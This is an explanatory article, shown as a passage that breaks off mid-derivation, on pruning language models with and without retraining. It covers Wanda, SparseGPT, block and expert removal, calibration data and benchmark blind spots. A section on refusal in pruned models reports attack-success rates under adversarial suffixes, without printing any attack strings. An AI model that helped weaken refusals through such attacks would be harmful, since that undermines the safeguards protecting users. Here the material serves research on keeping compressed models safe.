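# Pruning Language Models With and Without Retraining: Effects on Safety and Unmeasured Behaviour

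## What is pruning, and what counts as training-free?

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network so that it takes less memory, runs faster or costs less. The classic method, which is older than today's language models, is to remove the weights that appear to matter least, then train the rest until accuracy recovers. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so many people now skip that step. Others still retrain, sometimes on more than a hundred billion words of text. Both groups mostly judge the result by the same few benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of whether a pruned chatbot still declines harmful requests, treats social groups evenly or works as well in Swahili as in English.

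### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. There are usually billions of them, held in large matrices, and the matrices are grouped into a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block takes in a list of numbers for every token, computes an update from them and adds it to those numbers. Because blocks only add to these numbers, an engineer can delete a block and the rest of the model will still run, though perhaps badly.

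Inside a block, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, each head according to its own pattern. Feed-forward neurons then work on each token separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and sends the result through another set of weights. The largest model in *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from Mistral AI, has 14 billion weights in 40 blocks, each with 32 attention heads and 16,384 feed-forward neurons. The smallest has 3 billion weights in 26 blocks.

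Some models replace the single feed-forward part with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, since every expert must be loaded in case the router picks it.

### Why people prune

Developers often prune a model because it does not fit in the memory of the hardware they want to run it on. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model whose weights alone need 22.9 GiB, more than the 22 GiB available on the target graphics processor. NVIDIA cut the model to about 9 billion weights, which also left room for long inputs. Other developers prune models to run them on phones and laptops.

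Pruning can also save training. Mistral AI derived its three small models from a 24-billion-weight parent and trained them on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, where *Ministral 3* gives 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, two well-known model families. (The comparison leaves out what the parent itself cost to train.)

Quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, is a strong alternative to pruning. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the two on a common set of tests and found that quantization performed better. However, the two methods can be combined, and pruning can make a model shallower or narrower, which quantization cannot do.

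### Single weights, fixed patterns, whole components

Unstructured pruning, the finest-grained kind, sets individual weights to zero where they seem unimportant. It does comparatively little damage at a given sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), but the practical gain can be small. A matrix half full of zeros takes as much memory as before if the software stores each zero, and an ordinary chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) makes this criticism even of unstructured methods that run on specialised software.

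A compromise is to zero weights in a fixed pattern. 2:4 sparsity zeros two of every four consecutive weights, and a chip built for the pattern can skip them. NVIDIA and AMD processors and Meta's in-house accelerators support it, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). Restricting where the zeros go can lower accuracy. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a widely used method, and tested it on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing earns 25%. The original model scored 61%. The pruned model scored 48% when the zeros could go anywhere and 28% when they had to follow the 2:4 pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B lost much less, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

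Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads, blocks or experts. This shrinks the model's matrices, so it helps on any hardware. Li and Xu (2026), in *FN-Prune*, deleted half the experts of a Qwen3 model and reduced its memory footprint from 56.87 to 29.86 GiB. The drawback is that removing a whole block or neuron also removes its useful weights.

### What may follow the removal

Many methods start from one small problem. Take a single weight matrix $W$ and a batch of inputs $X$, obtained by running a calibration set (a small sample of text) through the dense model, which is the original model before anyone removes anything. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, write the task as

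$$\min_{M,\hat{W}} \; \| WX - (M \odot \hat{W})X \|_F^2$$

where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that determines which weights survive, $\hat{W}$ holds the values of the survivors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In words: pick the survivors, and adjust them, so that the matrix's output on the sample changes as little as possible. Picking $M$ is pruning proper. Adjusting $\hat{W}$ is repair, and the amount of repair varies enormously.

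Some pruning methods don't adjust the remaining weights at all. The popular method Wanda only picks which weights to remove, and Li and Xu only delete experts.

The next method is a closed-form correction. Once the mask is fixed, the problem above is ordinary least squares, so a formula gives the best values for the surviving weights directly. SparseGPT makes corrections of this kind. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*, do something similar for whole channels. They use linear regression to predict each removed channel from the remaining ones, then fold the prediction into the surviving weights. On BERT, a small older language model, one pruning rule at 50% removal lowered the average over eight language tests from 87.5 to 57.0, and the correction alone raised it to 78.4. With a better pruning rule, the correction raised the average from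 80.5 to 85.7.

Local reconstruction uses gradient training, which means repeatedly adjusting weights in the direction that reduces an error. It trains one part of the pruned model at a time, typically a block, to reproduce the dense model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes). A block contains several matrices and nonlinear functions, so a formula can't give the best weights, but each matrix can compensate for what the others lose to pruning.

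Retraining, which some papers call healing, is gradient training of the whole pruned model to recover quality. LoRA, a form of retraining that needs less compute, freezes the existing weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. After pruning with Wanda, Wagner and colleagues compared LoRA retraining with local reconstruction and with no repair. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

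| Model | What followed pruning | Training samples | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 50% unstructured | nothing | 0 | 9.14 | 56.6% | 3 minutes |
| | local reconstruction | 2,048 | 7.68 | 58.2% | 1.4 hours |
| | LoRA retraining | 131,072 | 7.70 | 58.1% | 19 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 2:4 | nothing | 0 | 16.01 | 59.6% | 3 minutes |
| | local reconstruction | 2,048 | 8.93 | 64.2% | 1.5 hours |
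| | LoRA retraining | 131,072 | 8.89 | 64.0% | 196 hours |

The two repairs perform equally well on these measures, but one needs far more resources than the other. The experiment did not test whether they leave the models equally well behaved.

Full retraining updates all the remaining weights. It is often done by distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, commonly the dense model itself. NVIDIA used Minitron, its prune-and-distil recipe, to distil the chat version of its 9-billion-weight model on about 136 billion tokens in four stages. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, retrained models of one to two billion weights on only one million tokens. Models described as "retrained" can therefore differ by about five orders of magnitude in the number of tokens used.

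The last possible step is renewed alignment training. NVIDIA's engineers followed most of their distillation with several rounds of preference and reinforcement learning.

### Where the line runs

From here on, training-free pruning means removing parts of a model with no gradient training afterwards, though closed-form corrections are allowed. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) draws the same boundary and counts numerical compensation of the surviving weights as training-free. *CAST* (2025) also divides methods into training-free and training-based. Local reconstruction falls between the two. Wagner and colleagues also distinguish it from retraining because its targets are the dense model's activations, whereas retraining, as they define it, uses the true labels of a training text.

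The boundary is useful but somewhat artificial. For a single matrix, gradient descent and the least-squares formula are two ways of solving the same problem, so the choice between them seems unlikely to decide whether a model stays safe. Safety probably depends more on how far the weights can move, what data is used to adjust them, and what target they are adjusted towards.

Training-free pruning can still use data. Li and Xu ran about 2.4 million tokens, more than twice the basic healing budget of Dhoka and colleagues, through one small model to rank its experts. Unlike healing, this only influenced which experts were removed and did not change the remaining weights.

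"Post-training pruning" means pruning a model that has already been trained, whether or not it is repaired afterwards. The term can be confusing because "post-training" on its own usually means the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Before or after alignment training

Developers make a chat model in two main phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both for an open family of models. The first phase, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text and has had little training in how to handle a user's request. The second phase used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for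 those that score well. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, the first phase took about 47 days and the second about nine.

Alignment training is the part of this process that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The share of its data that concerns harm can be tiny. About 2,000 of the roughly 11.5 million example answers for NVIDIA's model were labelled "safety". A developer who retrains on a general mixture may therefore include almost no safety data, although the small amount does not prove that the behaviour it teaches is fragile.

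The order of pruning and alignment training therefore affects what a test of the finished model can show. Mistral AI pruned and distilled a base model, then did the alignment training on each small model separately. Refusals in those models come from training done after pruning, so they are little evidence of how pruning affects refusals. When someone prunes a finished chat model and does no further training, whatever makes the model refuse requests has to survive in the remaining weights. If they then retrain the model, that refusal behaviour has to survive the retraining too.

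NVIDIA's engineers pruned after alignment, distilled and then aligned again. The later rounds of alignment were for tool use, instruction following and helpfulness in chat, so a model that has been "aligned again" has not necessarily had its safety training repeated.

### What pruning papers measure

The standard first number is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

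where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The test text is usually WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

The second number is average accuracy on short tests of knowledge and common sense. Wagner and colleagues average seven of these tests, while Li and Xu report three, plus grade-school mathematics. Most of the tests are multiple choice, and the usual scoring procedure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without requiring it to write an answer.

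This suite takes little compute to run and makes papers comparable, and a model that fails it is certainly broken. But it doesn't test refusals, bias, privacy, tool use or most languages other than English. Von Rad and colleagues criticize the compression literature in general for these omissions, and Dhoka and colleagues make a similar criticism of work on removing blocks. Large industrial releases also omit such tests. For example, the long benchmark list in *Ministral 3* contains no refusal test.

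The gap appears even within question answering. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and had it answer questions in its own words. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both as multiple choice and in its own words, there were 39% on which the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer.

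An average can also mislead by staying the same while individual answers change. Suppose a dense model and its pruned version each get 70 of 100 questions right, but ten of the questions the pruned model gets right are ones the dense model got wrong. At least twenty answers have then changed, because the pruned model must also have missed ten that the dense model got right. A flip is an answer that differs between the dense and the compressed model, whether or not accuracy changes.

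Retention, the pruned model's score divided by the dense model's score on the same test, can also mislead when the dense model's score is low. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen blocks of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its MMLU score fell from 32% to about 24%, which is no better than guessing but still counts as 76% retention. Its score for calling external tools fell from 54% to zero.

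Safety scores have similar floors. The two most important measures are the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines. Dhoka and colleagues average the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on 100 harmless ones. A model that answers everything scores 50%, as does one that declines everything. A single safety score can therefore hide whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse, and the two failures need different remedies.

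Suppose someone prunes an aligned chat model and its benchmark average barely drops. What happened to the behaviour that the benchmark didn't cover, and would retraining the model make that behaviour better or worse?

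## How does training-free pruning choose what to remove?

Most training-free methods try to keep each weight matrix's output on the calibration set close to the dense model's. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note in *SparseGPT* that jointly choosing which weights to keep and what values to give them is NP-hard, so nobody can expect to solve it exactly for a large matrix. A single output of a matrix in a 7-billion-weight model may depend on 4,096 weights, and there are more than $10^{1200}$ ways to keep half of them.

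Practical methods therefore approximate by giving each weight, block or expert an importance score and removing those with the lowest scores, usually one matrix at a time. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score and whether they adjust the remaining weights.

### Magnitude pruning and outlier inputs

The simplest score is the absolute value of the weight, $|W_{ij}|$. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and needs no data. It has worked well on smaller networks but fails at low sparsity on many large language models. On OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method reached 60% sparsity with a minor loss of accuracy.

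A weight's effect depends on the number it multiplies, which magnitude pruning ignores. Take an output $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ in which $w_1$ is the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning always removes $w_1$, but if $x_1$ is usually much larger than $x_2$, then $w_1x_1$ may be most of the output.

Large language models contain many small weights that can matter more than larger ones because the internal numbers they multiply are much larger. Dettmers and colleagues found that in models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few of these internal numbers are about 100 times larger than the rest, and that setting these outliers to zero badly damages the model's predictions. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this finding.

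Sun and colleagues compared three methods on Meta's LLaMA models at 50% unstructured sparsity, with no retraining. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 5.68 | 5.09 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 20.21 | 7.54 | 5.90 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 6.21 | 5.31 | 4.57 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 6.15 | 5.24 | 4.57 |

Magnitude pruning does far less damage to the two larger models, so outliers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The damage also depends on which weights are compared with each other. When Sun and colleagues ranked magnitudes only among weights that share an input, instead of across the whole matrix, perplexity on the 7B model fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Under that rule every input, including the outliers, keeps half of its weights, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

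### Wanda

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, multiplies each weight's size by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes across all tokens in the calibration set, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The score has an exact meaning. If someone removes the weight $W_{ij}$ and nothing else, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, and the size of that change over the whole calibration set is $S_{ij}$. With several removals the errors can add up or cancel. For two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ feeding the same output, the squared error is

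$$S_1^2 + S_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,(X_1 \cdot X_2)$$

and Wanda ignores the last term. It would be zero if the two inputs were uncorrelated.

The procedure is short:

1. Run the calibration set through the first block and record the size of every input. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text.
2. For each output separately, zero the lowest-scoring half of the weights that feed it.
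3. Run the same text through the pruned block to get the inputs for the next one, and repeat.

Wanda computed its scores for LLaMA-7B in about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, not counting the pass through the model that both need. Wanda also needs very little calibration text. With a single sequence, the pruned 7B model still reached a perplexity of 7.66.

The calibration text affects which weights Wanda removes, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two weights, 0.5 and 2.0, feed one output and one must be removed. On web text, their inputs have norms of 8 and 1, so their scores are 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 2.0 × 1 = 2. Wanda removes the second weight, although it is four times larger.

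Now suppose the second input is large mainly on harmful requests. If adding such requests to the calibration set raises the second input's norm to 6 and leaves the first's at 8, the scores become 4 and 12. Pruning then removes the first weight and keeps the second, even though the model, the sparsity and the algorithm haven't changed.

A few harmful requests in the calibration text can be enough to keep a weight from being pruned, because norms combine through their squares and a rare but strong signal has a large effect. Suppose the second input has a norm of 1 on 128 web sequences and would have a norm of 12 on 128 sequences of harmful requests. Replacing a quarter of the web sequences with harmful requests would raise the norm to about 6. Replacing just three would raise it to about 2.1, which gives a score slightly above 4, enough to keep the weight. Weights in real models may not divide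 so neatly, but Wanda's formula makes its choices depend on the calibration data, even though it needs no training.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT starts from the same error but also takes account of how inputs vary together, and it changes the surviving weights to compensate for each removal. Let $H = XX^\top$, a matrix that records, for each pair of inputs, how strongly they rise and fall together on the calibration set. For one output with weights $w$, removing weight $m$ has a cost $\varepsilon_m$ and calls for a correction $\delta_m$:

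$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

The correction is a list of changes to the weights that feed this output. A weight's score is the squared error that remains after removing it and making the best possible correction. The formulas for both come from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method, and are exact when only one weight is removed.

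In the example, removing the weight of 2.0 leaves a squared error of 4 on web text. If the two inputs are partly correlated, with $X_1 \cdot X_2 = 4$, the first input can replace some of what the second one contributed. The formula raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.625, and the squared error falls to 3. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the first weight would not change and the squared error would equal the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues derive their score from SparseGPT's by dropping the correlations between inputs.

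Applying the exact solution to a whole matrix would take too long, because each output has its own mask and so needs its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the later weights to compensate for each removal. All outputs can then share one sequence of inverses. The algorithm picks the mask for 128 inputs at a time, so it makes later choices using weights that have already been corrected. It can prune OPT-175B in under four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

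At 50% unstructured sparsity, corrections barely improve on Wanda, as the perplexities above show. They help more at higher sparsity. At 70% on LLaMA-7B, adding them to Wanda lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the resulting model is still of little use, since the dense model's perplexity is 5.68.

SparseGPT uses the calibration text twice, first to choose which weights to keep and then to update them. This may be the more important difference for behaviour that nobody tests. Local reconstruction relies on that text even more, because it trains whole blocks on it.

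### Removing whole blocks

A block adds an update to the numbers it takes in, so one way to judge its importance is to ask how much those numbers change. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their measure Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^\top X_{i+1,t}}{\|X_{i,t}\|_2\,\|X_{i+1,t}\|_2}\right]$$

$X_{i,t}$ is the list of numbers for token $t$ as it enters block $i$, and $X_{i+1,t}$ is the list as it leaves. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A block that barely changes the list's direction scores close to zero. ShortGPT runs a sample of books through the model, averages each block's score over all tokens and deletes the lowest-scoring blocks. These tend to be in the middle and later parts of the model.

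Because the score is an average, a block that makes a large change on a few tokens and almost none on the rest can look dispensable. The score also doesn't measure what the change is for.

Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B in this way, without retraining. Its average score over 13 tests fell from 47.8 to 41.2, or 86% of the original, and its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. But on XSum, where the model writes a summary of a news article, its score fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The XSum score of Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese model, collapsed similarly, while the 13-billion-weight versions of both models kept between 60% and 75% of theirs. Most of the other tests only require the model to choose among given answers. Without XSum, a developer would have seen a higher average and no sign that a 7-billion-weight model could no longer summarise.

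Deleting blocks also leaves the next surviving block with inputs unlike those it received in the dense model. Training-free patches are meant to correct this mismatch. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev and Ali, 2025) uses a small calibration set to estimate a linear map that approximates the removed blocks. The map can be merged into the neighbouring weights, so it adds no parameters to the pruned model. Shopkhoev and Ali report that the pruned model keeps about 90% of the dense model's performance with up to 25% of the model removed.

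LinearPatch, the method in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025), can be added to existing methods for choosing which blocks to remove. With 5 of 32 blocks removed from a LLaMA model, it raised retention on question answering from 89.3% to 91.9% when ShortGPT chose the blocks, and from 90.8% to 94.2% when LLM-Streamline chose them.

These gains are useful and take almost no computation, but a linear map applies the same matrix to every token, whereas the removed blocks could respond quite differently to different inputs. A patch seems better suited to restoring the blocks' usual behaviour than their behaviour in unusual cases, and it can only be fitted to cases in the calibration text.

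### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a natural unit to remove. An obvious rule is to delete the experts that the router picks least often, but an expert that is rarely picked may be important when it is. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score expert $j$ by

$$S_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in A_j}\; g_j(x)\,\|f_j(x)\|_2$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output for token $x$, $g_j(x)$ is the weight the router gives that output, and $A_j$ is the set of calibration tokens for which the router picks the expert. The average leaves out every other token, so rare use does not lower the score. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer and does no further training.

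The choice of score can greatly affect how accurate the pruned model is. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model. Its average accuracy on code-generation tests fell from 63.6% to 61.9% when they chose the experts with REAP, but to 1.0% when they deleted the least-used experts.

Even when REAP preserved coding ability, it could damage other abilities. Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, scored 63.1% on the same kind of coding tests before pruning and 62.4% after REAP removed half its experts. Its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, although the calibration data for the largest models included examples of tool calls.

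REAP's protection of rarely used experts also depends on the calibration text containing something those experts are used for. If the router never picks an expert on that text, there is nothing to average. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and several pruned models could no longer produce coherent output and scored 0%.

### How much the calibration text matters

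For years, researchers usually used C4 as calibration text, with little discussion. Williams and Aletras's *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) was the first extensive study of this choice, and it concluded that calibration data can substantially influence a compressed model. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that C4 gives consistently robust results but not the best ones. It also found that calibrating on a task's own data does not necessarily give better results on that task than calibrating on general text.

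Suitable calibration text has helped pruned models with multi-step reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT and tested it on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. The pruned model scored 36.9% with the default web text and 55.0% with text drawn equally from the training questions of GSM8K, a harder mathematics set and a science exam. The unpruned model scored 76.8%, so changing the text recovered nearly half the loss at the same sparsity and without training.

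The MMLU score also rose, from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by less than a point. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the GSM8K gain was smaller, from 74.9% to 80.1%, and HellaSwag fell by about four points. SparseGPT adjusts weights to fit the calibration questions, which closely resembled the test questions, so the gains may be smaller on other forms of mathematics.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, show a similar pattern. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), calibrating on worked mathematics improved accuracy on hard mathematics tests by 7.1% to 8.4% compared with calibrating on pretraining text. Calibrating on text the dense model generated, including its working, gave the best results on nearly every test.

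*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one calibration text can protect some abilities at the expense of others. The researchers pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, using 128 calibration sequences each time and changing only the source of the sequences. The figures are retention in percent, averaged over eight random seeds.

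| Calibration text | General language and trivia | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath, mathematics problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Pruning with C4 removes almost all of the model's ability to program, but a developer who tested only common sense would conclude that the choice of calibration data hardly matters. The equal mixture had the best overall average, ahead of all 15 single sources that Xu and colleagues tried, but it was not the best on every ability. Because the number of weights to keep is fixed, protecting one ability can weaken another.

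The choice of calibration text matters more as pruning removes more weights. With SparseGPT, the mixture's advantage over C4 in overall retention was 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and 18.8 points at 60%. With Wanda, the advantage at 60% was only 3.8 points. This difference is consistent with SparseGPT also using the text to rewrite the surviving weights, which Wanda leaves unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, Wanda's gap was about 14 points, so a method can be sensitive to its calibration text even if it doesn't rewrite the surviving weights.

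Other methods and tasks vary widely:

- *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that ShortGPT removed the same blocks whichever calibration set it used, while SliceGPT, which shrinks the width of the model's matrices, was highly sensitive to the choice.
- Kim and colleagues (2026), whose work *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) summarises, found that the blocks that look redundant can change substantially with the calibration objective. ShortGPT's stability may therefore belong to its score more than to the models.
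- In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), sentiment classification and question answering depended strongly on the calibration text, but judging whether two sentences mean the same did not. One pruned model classified Yelp reviews with 74% accuracy after calibration on Wikipedia text and about 60% after calibration on other sets.

Few studies have put safety prompts into the calibration set. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) did so in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they used Wanda to prune two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to 50% sparsity. They used two calibration sets, the first made up of harmful requests with refusals written by Llama-2, and the second of ordinary instructions with anything related to safety filtered out. They then tested each pruned model on 100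 harmful requests from the same collection as those in the first set, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Model and test | Dense | Pruned, safety calibration | Pruned, ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain requests | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2, adversarial suffixes | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3, plain requests | 1% | 1% | 4% |
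| Llama-3, adversarial suffixes | 1% | 4% | 13% |

(An adversarial suffix is a string added to a request to make the model comply. The plain requests went in without the formatting of a chat, which may be why the dense Llama-2 does worse on them.)

The safety calibration clearly helped against adversarial suffixes, but it did not fully restore either model. On plain requests, the two calibration sets gave the same result for Llama-2 and differed by three points for Llama-3. This is close to a real case of the Wanda example, and the effect is in the direction the formula suggests. The test was small, though, and because the calibration and test requests came from one source, the benefit might not carry over to other kinds of harm. Attack success on harmful requests also doesn't measure over-refusal, and a model calibrated only on refusals might well decline more harmless requests too.

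### What a small layer error guarantees

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a pruned matrix and the original. Wanda and SparseGPT prune so that $\|\Delta X\|_F^2$ is small, where $X$ holds the inputs from the calibration text. A small value means that the pruned matrix's outputs on that text are close to the original's. On other text, with inputs $X'$, the error is $\|\Delta X'\|_F^2$, which can be much larger if $X'$ has large values in inputs that were small in $X$. In the Wanda example, removing the second weight causes a squared error of 4 on web text, but 144 on text where that weight's input has a norm of 6.

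Even a small error on the right text does not guarantee that the pruned model will behave like the original. The objective gives equal weight to every output of a matrix, whether or not a refusal depends on it. Frantar and Alistarh describe their method as "entirely local", meaning that each correction preserves one layer's outputs and uses no information about the model's final answer. Small errors can grow or shrink in later blocks, and a small change in the probability of the first word may turn a refusal into an answer.

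A behaviour left out of the calibration text can still survive pruning, because ordinary text uses many of the same weights. Chhabra and Khalili filtered safety-related prompts out of the calibration set, yet Llama-2's refusals of plain requests survived almost unchanged, while its resistance to adversarial suffixes weakened. A developer could not have predicted either result from the layer error alone.

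## Why does retraining after pruning raise benchmark scores?

Training-free pruning methods are designed to keep each layer's outputs close to the dense model's, but this doesn't guarantee that the final predictions will stay close too. Retraining adjusts the whole pruned model to improve the final predictions directly. Scores rise partly because retraining repairs damage from pruning and partly because it teaches the model things close to what the benchmarks measure. It is hard to tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

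### Next-token loss on ordinary text

The simplest kind of retraining continues the model's pretraining. For a text of $N$ tokens, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the surviving weights. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of this loss. A developer who retrains on web text is therefore minimising the first number that pruning papers report, on text fairly similar to the test text. Multiple-choice scores tend to follow, since they usually depend on next-token probabilities too.

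*Sheared LLaMA* (2023) is a well-known recipe of this kind. Its first stage attaches a mask variable to every layer, head, neuron and channel, then trains the masks and weights together until the model has a size and shape chosen in advance. The second stage is continued pretraining, during which a technique called dynamic batch loading shifts the mixture of training text towards the sources on which the model lags furthest behind. This can correct a deficit in code, for example, but a behaviour that doesn't correspond to any source of text has no influence on the mixture.

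### Instruction data and LoRA

Continued pretraining takes billions of tokens, but Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) used far fewer in *LLM-Pruner*. They removed groups of interdependent heads and neurons, then trained LoRA matrices for two passes over about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. This took three hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average accuracy in percent on common-sense tests for their best-scoring variant on each model.

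| Model and share removed | Dense | Pruned | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 20% | 63.3 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 62.8 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| ChatGLM-6B, 10% | 47.1 | 46.2 | 47.3 |

LoRA recovered about half of what LLaMA had lost. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the seven tests, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. LLaMA's score on it rose from 59.4% to 69.5%. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA already trained for chat, gained much less. Its BoolQ score fell from 76.6% to 62.9% after pruning, then to 60.4% after LoRA, even though LoRA raised its average.

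After pruning and retraining, ChatGLM scored slightly higher than its dense version. ChatGLM is bilingual and was pretrained on limited English, so Ma and colleagues think the Alpaca examples improved its English, and they don't conclude that the pruned model is better. Retraining could also teach other models something new, to a lesser degree, so a model that retains most of its score after retraining may have both recovered lost abilities and gained new ones.

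Perplexity on two test texts fell quickly for the first 300 steps of retraining and then rose gradually. Ma and colleagues warn that a model trained for too long may overfit Alpaca and get worse at other tasks.

Instruction data may help because a pruned model can know an answer and still fail to give it in the form a test expects. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed increasing shares of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 30% removed, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it largely lost the ability to produce valid structured output. Its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly and was still over half the original with 50% removed. Salim and colleagues conclude that much of the loss on other tests may come from a failure to respond coherently rather than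 from lost knowledge.

They then retrained pruned models on general instructions, grade-school mathematics or both. General instructions helped more than mathematics, even on the mathematics test. However, the gains were only about one point on the overall average, and they trained each configuration only once. If the explanation is right, some of the benchmark improvement after retraining comes from relearning how to answer, which probably takes much less data than relearning facts.

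### Distillation

Distillation replaces the true next token with the predictions of the larger model, called the teacher. For each position in a text, the teacher gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_t(v)$, and the pruned model gives it $p_s(v)$. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v\in V} p_t(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log\frac{p_t(v \mid x_{<i})}{p_s(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

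Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. The loss is zero only when the pruned model's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Developers often divide both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies NVIDIA's recipe to a Polish model, uses this loss alone and ignores the true next token.

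The difference from next-token loss is easiest to see in the gradients. At temperature 1, the derivatives with respect to the pruned model's raw score for token $v$ at one position are

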